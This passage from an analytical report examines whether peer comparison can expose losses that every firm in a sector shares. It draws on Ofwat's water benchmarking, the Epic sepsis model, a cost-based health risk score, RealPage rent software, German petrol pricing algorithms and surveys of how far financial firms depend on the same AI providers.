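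The finding of harm is fairly weak evidence because the CMA needed only a realistic prospect of harm at this stage, Pennon stopped contesting the point, and the merger could not have affected price limits before the 2029 review. When Pennon bought Bournemouth Water in 2015, the CMA looked closely at Ofwat's models and provisionally decided that the 17 remaining comparators were enough. The review of Pennon's purchase of Bristol Water ended in 2022 with separate reporting, as the SES case did, and Oxera's general estimate of the lost precision was the same in both cases. The CMA noted that each successive merger can be expected to do more harm than the last, but the change in its conclusions may also reflect the lower standard of proof in the two later cases.

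### Did comparison hide a common failing?

The merger cases concern how well Ofwat could tell companies apart. They don't show whether it missed problems that all the companies had. If it missed one, it was most likely in the maintenance of pipes, pumps and treatment works.

Suppose each company needs to spend 100 a year to keep its network in good condition, but all of them spend 80. A formula based on past spending predicts 80. A company that starts to spend 100 now looks 25% more expensive than its peers, although it is the only one spending enough on maintenance. If Ofwat allows everyone 80, the next review starts from 80 again. After three five-year periods, each company has a maintenance backlog of 300, equal to three years of the required spending, that hasn't shown up in any ranking.

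The Independent Water Commission concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on a data-driven approach, and that its oversight of the companies' infrastructure and finances had been insufficient as a result. On maintenance, its *Summary Report* warns only that if past spending was too low, setting allowances from it could have carried the shortfall forward from one review to the next. The Commission did not put a figure on the shortfall, and the CMA's complaint in 2026 about the lack of robust evidence on the condition of assets suggests that there was no good basis for one.

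Ofwat once had an outside measure. In 2008 it required every company to assess the condition of its assets, how long they would last and what they would cost to replace. It expected the exercise to reduce the yearly charge for wear and tear, but the companies' figures implied a significant increase. Ofwat found their evidence unconvincing. It adjusted the charges for some companies but did not raise them across the industry. An industry-wide rise would have increased bills. According to the Independent Water Commission, the 2008 exercise was the only full revaluation since the industry was privatised in 1989.

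Ofwat may have been right to be sceptical, because companies gain from higher allowances. But Scotland's experience suggests that a large shortfall in renewals investment is at least possible. When Scotland began to base renewals funding on the cost of replacing assets, it found that planned investment had met only 40% of the need. That figure came from valuing the assets, not from the regulator's comparison of Scottish Water's costs with those of companies in England and Wales. It applies to one publicly owned company and can't be assumed to hold for the English ones.

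Ofwat's rules for business plans may have made a shortfall shared by all companies harder to discover. Thames Water stood to lose £141 million through a lower allowed return because Ofwat judged its plan for the 2024 review inadequate. The plan had asked for more money for maintenance, but Ofwat judged that the company had not justified the request. The Independent Water Commission heard that such penalties discouraged companies from stating how much they needed to spend. A company that asks for much more than its peers could be badly managed, or it could be the first to report a problem they all have. Thames is a doubtful example of a company reporting a shared problem, since it ranked worst in the industry on Ofwat's measures of asset health.

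The companies' finances are weaker evidence against comparison. Many companies took on large debts in the 2000s. Ofwat based allowed returns on a notional company with a set level of debt, and because debt usually costs less than equity, owners could profit by borrowing more than the notional company. Ofwat wrongly assumed that owners would rationally keep enough in reserve to withstand shocks, and a better choice of comparators would not have corrected that mistake. Ofwat also lacked the power, before 2021, to change a company's licence without the company's consent.

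### Other explanations for the failings

Pressure to keep bills low is the most obvious alternative explanation for poor maintenance. Several witnesses told the Independent Water Commission that Ofwat had put low bills ahead of long-term resilience. Ofwat replied that in its 2019 review it had rejected no schemes for being unaffordable to customers, but companies argued that its incentives had stopped them from proposing what was needed. The government also contributed to the failure of oversight by encouraging Ofwat, until fairly recently, to do less of it. A regulator under these pressures could have allowed too little money for maintenance even without comparing companies.

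The companies may also have received enough money and spent it on something else. Since 2014 Ofwat has given each company a total allowance, so managers can choose the cheapest mix of repairs and new equipment. A company that spends less on repairs can use the difference elsewhere or pay it out as dividends. In the 2024 review Ofwat began to reclaim money for work that companies fail to deliver, but this covers only about 38% of spending, most of it on enhancements. If companies diverted maintenance money, the problem was a lack of inspection. Comparison would still have made it worse, because the lower spending would have been used to set the next allowance.

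Most of the companies' own complaints are instead that Ofwat's comparisons made too little allowance for geography, history and existing performance, leaving companies in difficulty with too little money to recover. That would be unfair to individual companies, but it doesn't mean that Ofwat overlooked a failing they all had. Companies and investors, who would benefit from more generous treatment, supplied much of the evidence on both points.

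Scotland's investment shortfall makes it harder to blame comparison alone for England's. Scottish Water negotiates its priorities and charges with a body that represents its customers, yet its investment fell far short of the need. Short-sighted politics or poor information about old pipes could have produced the same result in both countries, and the evidence isn't enough to separate these causes. A shared loss in English water is plausible, and comparison would have helped to hide it, but nobody has shown how large it was or that comparison caused it.

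The Commission considered comparison necessary to protect customers from monopolies. It wanted the regulator to give roughly equal weight to the statistical models and to the judgement of supervisors who know each company well. It also proposed a separate maintenance allowance that companies could not spend on anything else, and a single water regulator for England to replace Ofwat and parts of three other bodies. The government announced on the day the report came out that it would abolish Ofwat. Comparison is likely to survive the change of regulator in some form, and the CMA kept the catch-up requirement in 2026.

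### How boards pay and dismiss chief executives

Company boards can use comparisons more freely than a regulator can. Many write them into pay contracts, and most of the performance-share awards that Colucci studied include them. Suppose a chief executive gets 10,000 shares if the company's three-year return is in the middle of its group, 20,000 if it is in the top quarter and none if it is in the bottom quarter. If share prices fall by 30% across the industry, the company's rank and the number of shares don't change, but the shares are worth 30% less, so the executive still bears part of the common shock.

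A shared loss also leaves the rank unchanged, and if it lasts, it may not affect later shareholder returns either. Return measures what shareholders gain relative to what they paid. Suppose investors value a company at ten times its yearly profit and receive the whole profit as a dividend. A company that earns 100 is worth 1,000 and returns 10% a year. If a lasting shared loss cuts its profit to 88, it is worth 880 and still returns 10%. Shareholders lose money once, when the price first reflects the loss, and those who buy afterwards earn a normal return. A limit on payouts when shareholders lose money would therefore not apply in any later year.

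Boards are less consistent when they dismiss chief executives. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 3,365 chief executive departures between 1993 and 2009. They found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the whole industry had done badly. A fall in industry performance from the 90th percentile to the 10th doubled the probability of dismissal.

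A board that fully allowed for common shocks would not do this. Some boards may mistake bad luck for bad management. Others may reason that a downturn exposes weaknesses that don't matter in good years, and the dismissals could then be justified. Either way, the finding counts against the prediction that boards will overlook a shared loss. If a shared AI system did badly at every firm in an industry, some boards would probably still blame the system or the managers who chose it.

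But boards react this way only to visibly poor results. In the earlier example, firms that earned 80 under human managers rose to 88 with an AI system that could have earned them 100. No board would dismiss anyone over a 10% rise, even though the owners lose 12 a year compared with what the system could have earned. If a later version raised that loss to 20, profits would fall back to 80 at every firm, unless the system had also become capable enough to make up the difference. A board that punishes industry-wide falls might well react to such a drop.

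## Case studies: faults in systems that many organisations shared

The English water companies made their own decisions, so any failing they had in common came from shared rules rather than shared software. But many hospitals, landlords and petrol stations have relied for years on the same software as others in their trade, and researchers have found faults in some of it. These cases can show whether a fault can persist in many organisations at once, and what exposes it.

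None of the systems was a language model, and none ran a whole organisation. The cases can't show how common shared faults are, because a fault becomes a case only after somebody discovers it. A fault that every user had and nobody could measure would leave no record, so the known cases probably make shared faults look easier to find than they are.

### A sepsis warning that missed two cases in three

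Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model in 2018 to warn staff which patients were at risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes, and a high enough score triggers an alert.

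Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Their main measure of accuracy was the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. A useless model gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the researchers found 63%.

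Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Wong and colleagues found that, with alerts set to a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It detected 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67%. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have detected about 460, so the model was better than chance, but seven out of eight alerts were false alarms. Alerts are most useful when doctors haven't already acted, and the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays it flagged.

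The errors affected patients who could have had earlier treatment and staff who had to deal with false alarms. The study didn't measure the harm to patients, and doctors recognise many cases without an alert.

Epic's higher figure came from a different definition of success. The company counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the start of each from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by recognising patients who doctors already suspect have sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes later research that supports this explanation. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after a patient's tests or treatment, when they were too late to help. Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model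 is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on an imprecise definition of sepsis.

Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, but comparing those rates would probably not have revealed that Epic's warning model was weak, because two hospitals using the same weak model gain equally little from it. A hospital without the model could have served as an independent comparison, but differences between the hospitals' patients would have made any effect of the model hard to see. Repeating Epic's own test would have reassured a hospital, because the test had the same fault as the model.

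Comparing hospitals did reveal differences in the model's accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests of the original model with accuracy figures from 47%, slightly worse than chance, to 83%. The loss therefore varied widely between hospitals, and one with a figure of 63% could have learned that others did better. But to calculate its figure, a hospital had to establish from its records which patients had had sepsis, and that is already an outside measure.

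In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. The original model kept running without sending alerts, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

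| Range across four health systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, where 50% is chance | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, with alerts set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

This time the results were in line with Epic's own figures of 83% to 86%. But the revised model still needs different alert settings at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed to send alerts at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed a score of 37. A hospital that copied its alert setting from another could miss many cases or give its staff too many false alarms. The accuracy figures also leave out some patients. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began within the first hour and before a blood count was available, when the model can't give a reliable score.

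In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. So organisations may keep using a model even after a shared fault is discovered in it.

### A risk score that measured spending instead of illness

The sepsis model predicted roughly what hospitals wanted to know, but inaccurately. American health systems also used a program to find patients with complex needs and give them extra help. Its predictions were accurate, but it ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost rather than by their needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

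The bias arose because cost is a poor measure of illness when people have unequal access to care. Suppose two patients are equally ill, and each needs care worth $10,000 a year. One gets all of it, while the other has trouble getting appointments and receives care worth $7,000. A perfect forecast of cost would rank the first patient higher. If the threshold for extra help is $8,000, only the first patient qualifies, even though the second is the one receiving too little care.

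Of the patients who received extra help, 17.7% were Black. Removing the bias would have raised that share to 46.5%. If the number of places had stayed the same, 288 of every 1,000 would have gone to different patients. The patients who missed out lost the most, but the health systems also suffered a loss that would not appear in their accounts, because they spent money meant for the sickest patients on people who needed it less.

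SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, puts the program's reach at 70 million patients a year, and the whole market for such tools at 150 to 200 million. The slides do not give the number of organisations.

A health system that compared itself with other users would have had little reason for concern. Its cost forecasts would have been about as accurate as theirs, and if Black patients had about 18% of the places everywhere, that share would have looked normal. Buying a different program might not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the one they studied as typical of the industry's approach, so a competing product would probably have predicted cost too and had the same fault. Exposing the fault required a comparator that chose patients by how ill they were.

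The researchers found the bias by checking whether patients with the same score were equally sick, using evidence such as signs of uncontrolled illness. A health system could in principle apply this outside measure to its own patients, but a routine check of predicted costs against actual costs would have given it no reason to do so.

### Rents at neighbouring buildings

In both medical cases, the organisations got less from the software than they could have. Pricing software is different because a high price usually benefits the firm's owner and harms its customers, so the owner has no loss to detect. Here the customers and the authorities that protect them are the principals who need a reliable comparison.

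RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the managers of apartment buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026) estimates that its programs covered about 4.2 million apartments in 2023. That was about a tenth of rental homes in American metropolitan areas, but over 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 apartments. The twenty largest management companies all used pricing software. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that nearly one in four rentals in multifamily housing used a RealPage algorithm. Managers could reject its recommendations but reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of them, so in practice the software often set the rent.

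Tenants judge whether a rent is reasonable by looking at similar buildings nearby. Suppose the landlords of three such buildings would each charge $1,500 a month if they competed, but the software they all use adds $25. A tenant who checks all three buildings finds the same rent of $1,525 and assumes that is the market rate. The tenant could notice the increase if a fourth landlord set the rent without the software and charged $1,500.

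But the fourth building competes with the other three. Once they charge more, it might be able to raise its rent to $1,510 without losing tenants, which would shrink the visible gap to $15. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the US Justice Department has alleged something similar, that the software's recommendations raise market prices even when landlords don't accept them. So a comparator in the same market can pass on part of the loss without using the system.

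Calder-Wang and Kim used data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 to test two explanations of what the software does. It may simply respond to changes in the market faster than managers do, or it may set rents as if one landlord owned all its users' buildings. When the rent goes up in one building, some tenants move to a neighbouring one. A landlord who owned both would still collect those tenants' rent, and would therefore charge more than separate owners would.

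| Comparison | If the software only responds faster | If it sets rents jointly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in the recession, 2008–2010 | Users have lower rents and fewer empty apartments | Users have higher rents and more empty apartments | Lower rents, fewer empty apartments |
| Users and non-users in the recovery, 2014–2016 | Users have higher rents and more empty apartments | Users have higher rents and more empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments |
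| Users in areas where more neighbours have the same program | Rents and occupancy rise or fall together | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments |

The recession results show that the software did respond faster, and tenants benefited at the time. The recovery results fit both explanations. The last comparison suggests joint pricing, but higher costs in those areas could have produced the same pattern.

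The researchers therefore modelled how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. They used the model to calculate the markup over cost that each landlord would charge to maximise its own profit, and the markup that users of the same program would charge to maximise their joint profit. Subtracting either markup from the actual rent gives the cost implied by that explanation of the rents. If the explanation is right, unexplained changes in that cost should be unrelated to factors that affect only the markup.

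The two main programs were YieldStar, owned by RealPage, and LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017. For the years before that purchase, the test favoured joint pricing among users of each program but found no significant evidence of it between users of different programs. In 2019, joint pricing implied an average markup $25 a month higher per apartment. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, though Calder-Wang and Kim put the total at about $1.5 billion.

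Having two programs helped the researchers separate the effect of sharing software from the effect of using any pricing software. After the purchase, more than 95% of the users they had identified were RealPage customers. The company kept the two programs separate, at least for a time. Fully merging them would have made that comparison impossible.

The test shows only which of two explanations fits better. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and do not claim that the landlords colluded in the legal sense. After the purchase, the test against joint pricing by all the combined customers was not statistically significant. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing information can change prices even when nobody colludes. A lawyer for RealPage said the company believes its use of data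 has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

ProPublica brought the practice to public attention with an investigation in 2022, and dozens of tenants then sued. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and six large landlords the following January. Prosecutors said that one landlord began increasing rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This compares the landlord's rents with its own earlier rents, not with its neighbours' rents, so the neighbours' use of the software can't hide the increase. But some of the increase could reflect a general rise in rents.

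RealPage and the Justice Department reached a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, explains the main terms. When recommending a rent, the software may use only the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage may still train its models on competing landlords' confidential data if the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also accept a court-appointed monitor.

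Other cases have continued. In the week of 2 October 2026, a court refused to dismiss an antitrust suit against RealPage, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). Later that month, a federal court in Tennessee approved class settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's suit, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

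The RealPage settlement restricts the data that the software can use, but competing landlords can still get rent recommendations from the same program. The American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop RealPage from recommending above-market prices. If landlords' use of the same method is enough to raise their rents together, tenants can't rely on comparisons with nearby buildings, even when landlords no longer share confidential data.

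### Petrol stations whose rivals also adopted

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) reports that, according to software developers, a large majority of users let the software set prices without human intervention. If so, the software made those users' pricing decisions, but not their other business decisions.

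Stations don't usually announce that they use such software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred its use from official price data that German disclosure rules had made available. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as a user if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

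A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because stations might have bought the software just when their margins were about to rise for other reasons. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software. A brand's head office may subsidise the software for its stations, and its decision to do so is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

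| Stations | Effect on profit margins |
|---|---|
| Average for stations that adopted | Up about 15% |
| Adopters with no local competitor | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, some of which adopted | No increase |
| Markets of two or three stations, all of which adopted | Up almost 40%, compared with similar markets where none adopted |

Drivers paid for the higher margins. A 40% increase would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11 cents. In a town with two stations, both using the software, a driver who compared them would have found no cheaper alternative. A study that looked only at the difference between the two stations' margins would not have shown the increase either.

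Assad and colleagues detected the increase because they could compare these towns with others where only some stations, or none, used the software. If the software had raised margins simply by forecasting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations without a local competitor. It did not, which suggests that it weakened competition.

The stations' responses to price cuts support the same conclusion. Where all the stations in a market had adopted, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but their response to price increases didn't change. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its competitors follow, so a faster response gives it less reason to cut.

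The study can't show whether stations had to share a program for this to happen, because the researchers didn't know which software each station used. Some pricing experiments with language models suggest that different programs might have had the same effect. Calder-Wang and Kim could identify the programs that landlords used, so their rent study is better evidence on shared software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to settle the question for petrol. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or petrol brands.

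Low adoption made the increase easier to find. If every German station had started using the software in the same month, the researchers would have had no towns without it to use as a comparison. They could still have compared margins with those of earlier years, or stations that had local competitors with those that had none. But a comparison with earlier years would have mixed the software's effect with every other change in the petrol market since then.

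## Surveys: how many firms depend on the same few AI providers

Researchers could find independent comparators among German petrol stations. Whether a board or regulator can do the same today depends on how many firms in an industry use AI, how many of them rely on the same system, and how much they let it decide. Official statistics cover the use of AI fairly well, but figures on shared suppliers are less complete. Outside British finance, there are almost no figures on how much firms let AI decide.

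### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% had used it and between 20% and 23% expected to. In the second quarter of 2026 the share was just over 21%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed.

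The share of firms planning to use AI within six months rose from about 9% at the start of 2025 to more than 20% a year later, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Some of that rise probably comes from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. Until October 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains. It now asks about AI used in "any business function", so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails counts.

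Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. The website Your AI Reference (2026) cites Census figures that put AI use at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, with data up to August 2026, shows use ranging from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

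At these rates, most American firms would still have independent comparators even in an extreme case. Suppose every finance firm that uses AI had the same system, let it make all the decisions and lost 12 as a result. About 66% of such a firm's peers would not have the loss. If those peers could earn as much as the firm would have earned without the loss, the firm would trail the peer average by about 8, and its board would have a fair chance of noticing.

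The consultancy McKinsey ran a survey that covered the use of AI agents, which comes closer to delegation. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey ran online from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, with 36% of the responses coming from the large organisations.

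A company can be scaling AI agents in one department while people run everything else. No more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in any single function, and in manufacturing only 3% did. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and its figures rely on individuals' reports about their employers.

### Three layers of dependence

Two firms' AI systems may have a great deal in common or almost nothing. The firms may buy the same vendor's product, such as a loan-screening program that runs on a general-purpose model. They may use the same model but add their own instructions and tools. Or they may use different models from the same provider.

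| What two firms share | What they therefore have in common | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor's product built on a model | The model, plus the vendor's instructions and default settings | Data, local settings, how often staff overrule it |
| A model | The model's training | Instructions, tools, data and the powers each firm gives it |
| A provider | The developer's methods and commercial terms | The model and everything around it |

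Firms that share a product come closest to the condition in the theory, though hospitals with the same sepsis model still got very different accuracy from it. Firms that share only an underlying model have more room to differ. British firms that use advanced models for cyber defence told regulators that the value they get depends less on the model than on the "harness", meaning the tools, data, workflows and controls around it, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. That is the firms' opinion about one task, but it is consistent with the experiment in which copies of a model made less similar errors when they had different roles. Using different providers does not guarantee independence, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

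Firms may also share a cloud provider, which supplies the computers that run their software. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers) reports that, after recent outages at Microsoft and Google, the Bank said financial institutions needed to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software. But an outage that stops ten banks is obvious to everyone, and it doesn't make the banks misjudge the same borrowers.

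### Suppliers to British finance

The most detailed figures on suppliers come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British financial firms. They ran their latest survey in July 2026 (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026) and published the results in October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The survey had 196 respondents, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered the full survey. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe those firms and not the whole sector.

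The 2026 figures below come from *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The earlier figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms responding | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses supplied by third parties | About 33% | 39% |
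| Share of the three largest cloud providers | 73% | 79% |
| Share of the three largest model providers | 44% | 54% |

Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material in 2026. The rise in concentration is less certain than it looks in the table, because different firms responded and the categories changed. The 2024 figure covers model providers in general, while the 2026 figure covers companies that provide their models to firms through an API.

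Ten large respondents accounted for 62% of all the highly material systems, so the overall third-party share of 53% doesn't show what a typical bank or insurer does. The share would be 53% if those ten bought 24% of their highly material systems from third parties and the other firms bought all of theirs, or if the ten bought 85% and the others bought none.

### Why market share does not prove shared conduct

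The 54% held by the three largest model providers is a share of the relationships firms reported. It does not mean that 54% of firms use the same model, or that 54% of decisions come from three models.

The three leading providers' combined 54% share of reported relationships doesn't determine how often two firms have the same provider. If the three leaders are equally large and all other providers are tiny, two relationships picked at random will be with the same provider about 10% of the time. If one leader has nearly all of the 54%, the figure is about 29%.

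A share of relationships also doesn't distinguish important uses from trivial ones. Suppose ten banks each have two model providers: one of the three market leaders and a small specialist that no other bank uses. The leaders then have 50% of the relationships, whatever the banks use each provider for. If the banks use the specialists for lending and the leaders for drafting emails, no two banks share a lending model, but if they do the reverse, all ten may depend on only three models for lending.

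### Several providers, and one model under several names

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, of which 352 are financial firms and the rest are AI vendors and regulators. Among the financial firms, 76% used OpenAI, 57% Google, 35% Anthropic and 15% DeepSeek.

These shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of the four providers. At least 33% must have used both OpenAI and Google, because those two shares add up to 133%. Two firms picked at random would both be OpenAI customers about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

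Using several providers makes a firm less dependent on any one of them, but it makes the firm a better comparator only if firms use different models for the same decision. If every bank used OpenAI for lending and Google for customer service, each would have two providers, but they would all still share a lending model.

Counting vendors can also understate how much firms depend on the same models. The Cambridge survey found that 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows built on outside foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to particular tasks. OpenAI was also the provider that AI vendors used most. A lender that replaces one vendor's product with another's may therefore end up with the same model.

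Suppose five lenders each buy a credit-assessment product from a different vendor, and four of the products run on the same model. A regulator who counted vendors would count five suppliers. If the four products make identical errors and the fifth makes unrelated ones, the average correlation between two lenders' errors is 0.6, and the five lenders provide about as much information as 1.5 independent comparators.

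The lenders might not know which model a vendor's product uses. In the British survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for third-party systems. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A firm can know which model a product uses without understanding how the model works. But the vendor could change the model later, and Lewis Silkin lists model updates among the matters firms now negotiate in their contracts.

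Regulators often buy from the same AI companies as the firms they oversee. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of financial regulators used OpenAI, and 31% were piloting or already using AI to watch markets and detect misconduct. If a regulator's system makes the same errors as the firms' systems, the regulator could miss the failings it is looking for.

### Which decisions firms leave to AI

Of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% (about two firms) had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommended actions that people then approved and carried out. Even including planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve outcomes for customers, execute trades or initiate payments.

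Some of the largest investors are just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of Financial Times reporting.

The 2% may understate how much AI decides, because it covers agents with broad autonomy. A much simpler system that no one calls an agent could also reject loan applications. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI to model credit risk and 57% to detect fraud, though these figures include systems that only advise.

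Staff may also approve recommendations without examining them, as many landlords seem to have done with rents. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk. The Centre thinks the problem is worst in software engineering, where AI produces code faster than people can review it. In the British survey, firms reported human approval and other checks before deployment more often than regular monitoring afterwards. A count of firms that require approval would be more useful alongside the share of recommendations that staff reject.

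### How close industries are to the theory's condition

None of these surveys identifies an industry in which a shared AI system makes most of the firms' decisions. British financial firms use AI widely, and a few companies supply much of it, but managers still hold most of the authority over decisions. A regulator comparing British banks can therefore still learn from differences between their managers, except perhaps on a narrow task where staff at many banks accept the recommendations of the same product.

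The American apartment and German petrol markets come closer to having every firm use the same system, but only for setting prices. The loss there falls mainly on customers, not on the firms' owners.

For most other industries, the available figures are too general to show how many firms rely on the same AI models. The regular Census questions on AI measure whether firms use it, and McKinsey's main figures measure whether they are scaling agents. To apply the theory, a regulator would need to know which model each firm uses for a particular decision, which product it comes in, and how often staff change the result. Suppose all ten lenders in a region use AI, six of them use the same model to assess mortgages, and staff at four of those six almost never overrule it. A survey would put AI use at 100%, but the share that matters for judging mortgage decisions is closer to 40%.

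Financial authorities know they lack such data. The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, drew partly on a survey of its members and found that their tracking of AI was at an early stage, with gaps in the data and no standard categories. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Board named dependence on third parties and correlations between markets among the risks particularly hard to monitor.

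The Board's work on suppliers focuses on how critical a service is, how many firms depend on the same supplier, and how easily they could replace it. These questions help assess the risk from an outage, but not whether a system that is working normally leads all its users to the same expensive choice. Replacement still matters once somebody has found a shared fault, and it may be slow. Only a minority of firms in the British survey had tested their plans for leaving a provider, and the Bank of England's panel of AI experts expects the ability to replace providers to grow more slowly than the use of AI, according to Head Topics' *Bank of England*.

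The FCA now expects firms to understand how concentrated their suppliers are, including any reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A bank that does this will learn which models it depends on, but somebody would have to collect answers from all its rivals to find out how many of them depend on the same ones.

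## Ways to restore an independent comparison

A regulator that learns that every lender in a region uses the same mortgage model still has to judge the lenders. It could keep a lender that makes decisions differently, study what happens when lenders change systems, judge lenders by a standard other than their peers, or examine the model itself. These remedies are useful for different questions, and few of them show the full size of a loss common to all the lenders.

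### Keeping a firm that decides differently

In the earlier example, AI-run firms lose 12 of a possible 100 and earn 88, while firms run by people earn 80. The table shows what the owner of an AI-run firm would learn from four kinds of independent comparator.

| Who runs the comparator | It could earn | It loses | It earns | The AI-run firm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 0 | 80 | 8 ahead |
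| An equally capable system | 100 | 5 | 95 | 7 behind |
| An equally capable system with a different failing | 100 | 12 | 88 | level |
| A weaker system | 92 | 4 | 88 | level |

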